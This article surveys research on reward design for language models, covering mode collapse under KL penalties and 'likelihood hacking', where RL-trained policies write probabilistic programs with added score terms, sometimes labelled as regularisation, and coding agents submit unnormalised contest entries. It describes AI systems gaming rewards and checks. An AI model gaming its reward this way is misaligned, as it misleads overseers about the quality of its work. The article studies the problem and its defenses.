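Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B. The base model writes A 9% of the time, B 1% of the time, and a wrong answer the other 90%. Wrong answers earn a reward of 0 and A earns 1. The table gives the best policy's probability of writing each answer when B also earns 1 and when B earns 1.1.

| Penalty weight b | A and B, equal rewards | A and B, with B earning 0.1 more |
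|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9% and 2.3% | 20.8% and 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 90.0% and 10.0% | 76.8% and 23.2% |
| 0.001 | 90.0% and 10.0% | 0% and 100% |

When the rewards are equal, A stays nine times as probable as B at every penalty weight. Long answers can differ far more in probability. If one correct solution is 20 nats more probable than another under the base model, it stays about 485 million times as probable. When the rewards differ even slightly, a weak penalty gives the better answer nearly all the probability. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a weight of 0.001 as common, and at that weight a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the better answer by e^100, or about 10⁴³.

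*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves only that, under a KL penalty, every output the base model can produce keeps some probability. It concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, which appears to contradict the point above. But an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ satisfies the proof and would in practice never be sampled.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B to write a random number, 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Most runs learned to give valid answers nearly every time, but all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up writing only one of the numbers, whatever the penalty weight. In most cases that number was 1, which was already more likely under the base model.

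The formula can't explain the runs that chose 2, because with equal rewards the best policy still prefers 1. Training itself must also have reduced variety, perhaps by reinforcing whichever answer happened to be ahead. *Beyond Mode Collapse* describes such a process, in which training reinforces the first successful solution it finds, and attributes it to reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree about the role of reverse KL and show that a forward-KL penalty can also lead to a policy with little variety.

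Their remedy, called MARA, raises the rewards of good answers that the base model considers improbable. Let z be the most probable answer in a batch among those above a chosen reward threshold. Every answer y above the threshold then receives

r(z) + b(log p(z) − log p(y))

In the example with equal rewards and b = 0.1, B's reward is now 1.22, and the best policy produces A and B equally often. The extra term cancels the likelihood reward inside the KL penalty, but only for good answers. The threshold matters because a bad answer that passes it would get a higher reward the less probable it is.

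In many runs of the number experiment with MARA, the model wrote 1 and 2 almost equally often and was just as accurate. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat prompts and counted distinct kinds of answer. The average was 4.01 before training, 3.88 after training with a standard method, and 4.14 or 4.62 with MARA, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the gain to 4.62 is reasonably clear.

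*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the loss of variety to the objective, and proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by that outcome's current probability. A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* called staying close to the original distribution "more of a hack" and argued that developers who want ten different answers should reward answers for differing from earlier ones.

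### Raters who prefer familiar text

Likelihood can also enter a reward without anyone putting it there. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, and that reward models trained on their ratings learn this preference. They describe the learned reward as

r(y) = true quality + α log p(y) + noise

where p is the base model and α measures the preference for probable text. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. The answers that were more probable per token tended to have higher ratings for helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

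These estimates may overstate the bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, so raters may have had good reason to find the more probable one more helpful. The relationship also can't hold for all text, since studies of the likelihood trap found that ratings fall again when text becomes very probable.

If the reward contains such a term, the best policy gives equally good answers probabilities proportional to p^(1 + α/b). In the example with two correct answers, setting b equal to α squares the ratio of the base model's probabilities, so A becomes 81 times as probable as B instead of nine times. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from log-likelihood per token, but the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer, so their values can't be used in it directly.

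The proposed remedy changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. The most typical response to a request for one joke is a well-known joke, while the most typical response to a request for five with probabilities is a varied list. When asked for US states in this way, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. When asked directly, it kept naming a few states, such as California and Texas.

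In creative writing, Zhang and colleagues report that the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct prompting and raised human ratings by 25.7%. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety, and more capable models benefited more. These results suggest that preference training leaves much of a model's variety intact but makes it harder to elicit with an ordinary prompt.

Asking for probabilities may matter less than asking for several answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain prompt to list all possible answers, on simple questions that have many. When each model could give up to 100 answers, adding a request for probabilities to the plain prompt raised the share of possible answers that Llama 8B found from 92.4% to 93.8%, but lowered GPT-4o's share from 92.8% to 87.2%. With Zhang and colleagues' original wording, Llama 8B found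 89.3% and GPT-4o found 77.6%.

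## Programs that report their own likelihood

A statistician can explain data by writing a model of how the data arose and checking how probable the data are under that model. A language model can be trained to do this too. It writes the statistical model as a computer program, and its reward is the log-likelihood that the program reports for the data.

A language model's final layer makes its next-token probabilities sum to 1, but a program that the policy writes has no such constraint. An energy-based model's unknown normalising constant is the same for every image, whereas each program has its own constant, which the policy controls. The policy can exploit this control to raise its reward, which *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar et al., 2026) calls likelihood hacking.

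### Probabilistic programs and marginal likelihood

A probabilistic program is ordinary code with three extra instructions:

- **Sample** draws an unknown quantity from a distribution.
- **Observe** takes a data point and a distribution, and adds the point's log-probability to a running total.
- **Score** adds any number the programmer likes to the same total.

Suppose the data are three flips of a coin with an unknown bias. A simple program samples the probability of heads, θ, uniformly between 0 and 1, then observes each flip as heads with probability θ. For a given θ, a particular sequence with k heads has probability θ^k (1 − θ)^(3 − k). Since θ is unknown, the program averages over all its possible values, which gives the marginal likelihood of the data y:

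Z(y) = ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(3 − k) dθ, from θ = 0 to 1

Z(y) is 1/4 for three heads or three tails, and 1/12 for each of the other six sequences. The program's reward is log Z(y), which is −1.39 nats for the first two sequences and −2.48 nats for the other six.

The score instruction has legitimate uses, such as encoding an expert's knowledge about θ. Most of the popular probabilistic programming languages have some version of it, because their designers assumed that the person writing the model wanted the model to be correct.

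### How a program can cheat

Three flips can come out in eight ways, and a true model's probabilities for the eight sequences sum to 1. The table compares the original program with three altered versions. One observes every flip twice, one never observes the flips, and one adds a score of 5.

| Heads | Number of sequences | Honest | Flips observed twice | Flips ignored | Score of 5 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
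| 0 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.143 | 1 | 37.1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 1 | 12.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 1 | 12.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.143 | 1 | 37.1 |
| Total over all eight | 8 | 1 | 0.343 | 8 | 148.4 |

A probability model of the flips assigns the eight possible outcomes non-negative probabilities that sum to 1. None of them can exceed 1, so no log-likelihood can exceed 0. The program with the added score reports log-likelihoods between +2.5 and +3.6 nats, so it is not a probability model of the flips.

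A cheating program can also keep its score at or below zero. The one that ignores the flips reports exactly 0 for every sequence, so it scores higher than the honest program, and a check for positive scores misses it. Catching it requires the normalisation test, which sums Z(y) over all possible datasets and checks that the total is 1.

Observing the flips twice lowers the reward, because squaring a probability makes it smaller, but observing continuous data twice can raise it. If a program models a sensor reading as normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, the density at the centre is 3.99. Counting the reading twice squares it to 15.9 and raises the log-likelihood from +1.38 to +2.77. A correctly normalised density can also exceed 1, so a positive log-likelihood does not prove that a program is exploiting the reward. The normalisation test for continuous data has to integrate over all possible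 readings.

Karwowski and colleagues define likelihood hacking as a total other than 1 for at least one setting of the program's inputs. By this definition, the program that observes the coin flips twice is hacking, even though the second observation lowers its reward.

### What the trained policies wrote

Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small instruction-tuned model, to write programs in PyMC, a Python library for probabilistic models. They used GRPO with no KL penalty. Each prompt included three new flips of a coin with random bias, and the model wrote 800 programs per step. The researchers capped rewards at +20 nats to keep training stable.

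| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 29 | 28 |
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs using PyMC's score instruction | 804 | 606 |
| Programs with a positive reward | 64 | 42 |
| Programs that reached the cap | 5 | 12 |

The researchers ran the normalisation test on five to ten programs every five steps. In each of the two runs, one of the eight programs tested had failed by step 5. The most extreme rewards were between +7 and +20 nats, and every program that earned more than +3 used the score instruction.

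In some of these programs, the policy labelled the extra term as regularisation, the usual name for a term that discourages extreme parameter values. In another, it named the term "bias_prior" and added −10 log(θ + 10⁻⁶), which adds about 7 nats for a fair coin and 69 when θ is 0.001. Programmers often give extra terms such names, so the policy may simply have copied the habit from its training data, even though the labels look like camouflage.

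These results show that the exploit is easy to find, but they are much weaker evidence that training made it common. Only 0.4% of valid programs in the first run and 0.2% in the second had a positive reward. The prompt also listed the score instruction among the constructs the policy was allowed to use.

Untrained models sometimes write such programs too. A rough classifier flagged 0.79% of 1,400 programs from seven other language models as exploits. At that rate, a batch of 800 would contain about six before any training, and one of the exploits that Karwowski and colleagues list, with a reward of +7.62, comes from step 0. Across six training runs without safeguards, the normalisation test flagged 11 of 961 sampled programs, or 1.1%. The two rates are close, though they come from different tests and models. They hardly support the statement by Karwowski and colleagues, in the abstract of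 the conference version, that training drove violations "well above the untrained-model baseline".

A second experiment used a harder task, predicting one continuous quantity from another. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote programs in Stan, another probabilistic language, and the reward was the log-density of held-out points given the training points:

log Z(training data and new point) − log Z(training data)

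A fixed bonus cancels in this difference, but a bonus that depends on the data does not. One program added its squared prediction errors to its score, so worse predictions scored higher. It scored 1,841.57 when the average was −2.86.

Even so, the share of exploits showed no clear upward trend over the 200 training steps. The policy settled on a few correct programs, and by the end only about 5% of its programs were distinct. Karwowski and colleagues think this mode collapse kept the policy from learning the exploits, but they did not test that explanation.

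### Unnormalised entries in a public contest

People and coding agents have run into the same problem without any reinforcement learning. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a contest to build the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes and trains in ten minutes. Entries were scored in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text. The score was computed from probabilities that each entry's own code reported. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) gives a score of 1.2244 for the baseline and 1.058 for the best verified entry.

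In *Record*, RoyiRa (2026) submitted an entry that scored 0.1003, which corresponds to a typical probability of 93% for each byte, compared with 48% for the best verified entry. The same model scored 1.1271 before the entry adapted it to the test text and added caches (tables of phrases that have already appeared in that text). An organiser rejected the entry because its caches "do not renormalize correctly" and because the entry used the correct next token when mixing probabilities.

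As an exaggerated example of how this can go wrong, suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens and a faulty cache returns 0.9 for any token the program looks up. The program averages this with the language model's probability. If the model gives the correct token 0.1, the average is 0.5, a large improvement. But every other token would also get at least 0.45, so the probabilities would sum to about 450 instead of 1. The program never computes that sum because it looks up only the token that came next.

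Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 entries with scores below 0.9 from their analysis because they suspected that test data had leaked into them. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that the vast majority of entrants used coding agents, and that agents sometimes copied invalid ideas from entries with unusually good scores. Copying whatever scores best is also a form of optimisation, and it can spread an exploit that only one entrant found.

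### A language that rules the exploit out

Karwowski and colleagues designed a small probabilistic language in which likelihood hacking is impossible. It has three rules:

1. The program must use each data point exactly once, by observing it, and may observe nothing else. After that, the point becomes an ordinary value that later steps can use.
2. There is no score instruction.
3. The program may not add two densities together, since the sum would have a total of 2. Weighted mixtures, whose weights sum to 1, are allowed.

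The first rule prevents a program from counting a flip twice, ignoring it, or looking at it before predicting it. Without this rule, a program could set the probability of heads to 1 whenever the flip was heads, and so "predict" every dataset perfectly.

The soundness theorem states that, for every program that obeys these rules and every setting of its inputs, the total over all possible datasets is 1. For three flips and a fixed θ, the total has this form:

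Σ q(y₁) × Σ q(y₂ | y₁) × Σ q(y₃ | y₁, y₂)

Each sum runs over heads and tails and covers everything to its right. The last sum is 1 whatever the first two flips were, because the third flip's probabilities add up to 1. The second sum is then 1 for the same reason, and so is the first. Under the rules, there is exactly one normalized factor per data point and no other factors. Since the total is 1 for every θ, it is still 1 after averaging over θ. The full proof applies this reasoning to each way of building a program, including if-statements, whose two branches must observe the same data.

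The guarantee does not depend on how capable the policy is or how long it trains. It does require banning some honest programs.

### Checkers for real languages

Two checkers apply these rules to languages that people use. SafePyMC inspects a PyMC model before it runs and rejects it if it contains score terms or custom densities, or if it doesn't observe the data provided. It rejected all 20 exploits that Karwowski and colleagues had collected, and accepted a program that contained no exploit.

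That test was easy because the 20 exploits came from the programs with the highest rewards. These programs relied on the score instruction, so banning that one instruction was enough. The test also included only one honest program, too few to show how often SafePyMC raises false alarms. In a larger check of 37,339 valid programs, SafePyMC rejected all 116 that had earned positive rewards. However, Python lets a program modify its own objects while it runs, so no checker of this kind can catch every exploit.

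Stan is more restrictive, so it allows stronger guarantees. SafeStan checks a program's text before the program runs, and its full version is designed to accept only normalised models. The researchers translated the policy's PyMC programs into Stan and checked them with a lighter version of SafeStan during 12 steps of training. Eight of the 4,800 programs were penalised, five of them only because a comment mentioned the score instruction. Exploits were too rare from the start for the run to show whether the penalty discourages them.

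To estimate how many existing Stan models could meet the restrictions, Karwowski and colleagues had a language model try to convert 1,163 of them. It classified 315 as already compliant and another 406 as needing only mechanical changes, which makes 62% compatible. The researchers ran both versions of each compatible Stan model to confirm that the results matched. The most common obstacle was a flat prior, which spreads belief evenly over an infinite range and so cannot sum to 1. Replacing these priors with very wide proper ones, and adding a built-in instruction for mixtures, would raise the compatible share to a projected 79.5%.

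### What remains open to exploitation

The theorem concerns the exact marginal likelihood, but the reward is usually an estimate. In the coin experiment, the estimate came from a sampling algorithm that tracked 500 guesses at the unknown quantities. A policy could write a normalised program for which the algorithm overestimates the likelihood, or one that causes a numerical overflow. Karwowski and colleagues leave both problems unsolved, and expect overestimation to matter more for complex models, whose likelihoods can only be approximated.

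Continuous data leave another gap because, as Karwowski and colleagues note, a program in the safe language can report an infinite density for a particular dataset. In theory, data from a continuous distribution almost never land exactly on such a point. But real measurements are rounded, so a policy could earn a huge reward by putting a very narrow spike at a common value, such as zero, while keeping the total probability at 1.

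### Why held-out data make likelihood a sound target

Normalisation limits the total probability a model can assign, but not how the model distributes it across outputs. The translation models that favoured the empty string were properly normalised, and so was the faulty coin model that gave too much probability to all tails. A program that made the same mistake would pass every check described here.

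The mistake earns almost nothing in this setting, because the policy does not choose the data. As with the known answer to a maths problem, someone else supplies what the program has to score. If the held-out data come from a distribution h and the program defines a normalised distribution q, the expected reward is

E_h[log q(y)] = −H(h) − KL(h || q)

The entropy H(h) does not depend on the program, so the program can raise its expected reward only by bringing q closer to h, as measured by the forward KL that ordinary training minimizes. With the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a program that gives heads a probability of 0.6 gets an average reward of −0.67 nats per flip. One that gives heads 0.9 gets −0.98, because its reward is very low whenever the coin lands tails. A policy that also chose the flips could get 0 by always choosing heads and giving it a probability of 1, much as a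 model rewarded for its own confidence can raise its reward by becoming more certain.

The argument holds only if the program is normalised, since a score term would otherwise raise the reward without bringing q closer to h. The policy must also not have seen the data. If it knew the three flips in advance, it could write a normalised program that assigned probability 1 to that sequence, and earn the maximum reward for a useless model.

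Even a program that legitimately earns the best score on held-out data can be trusted only as a description of those data. If developers froze it and used it to reward a second policy's outputs, training would again reward exploiting the program's small errors.
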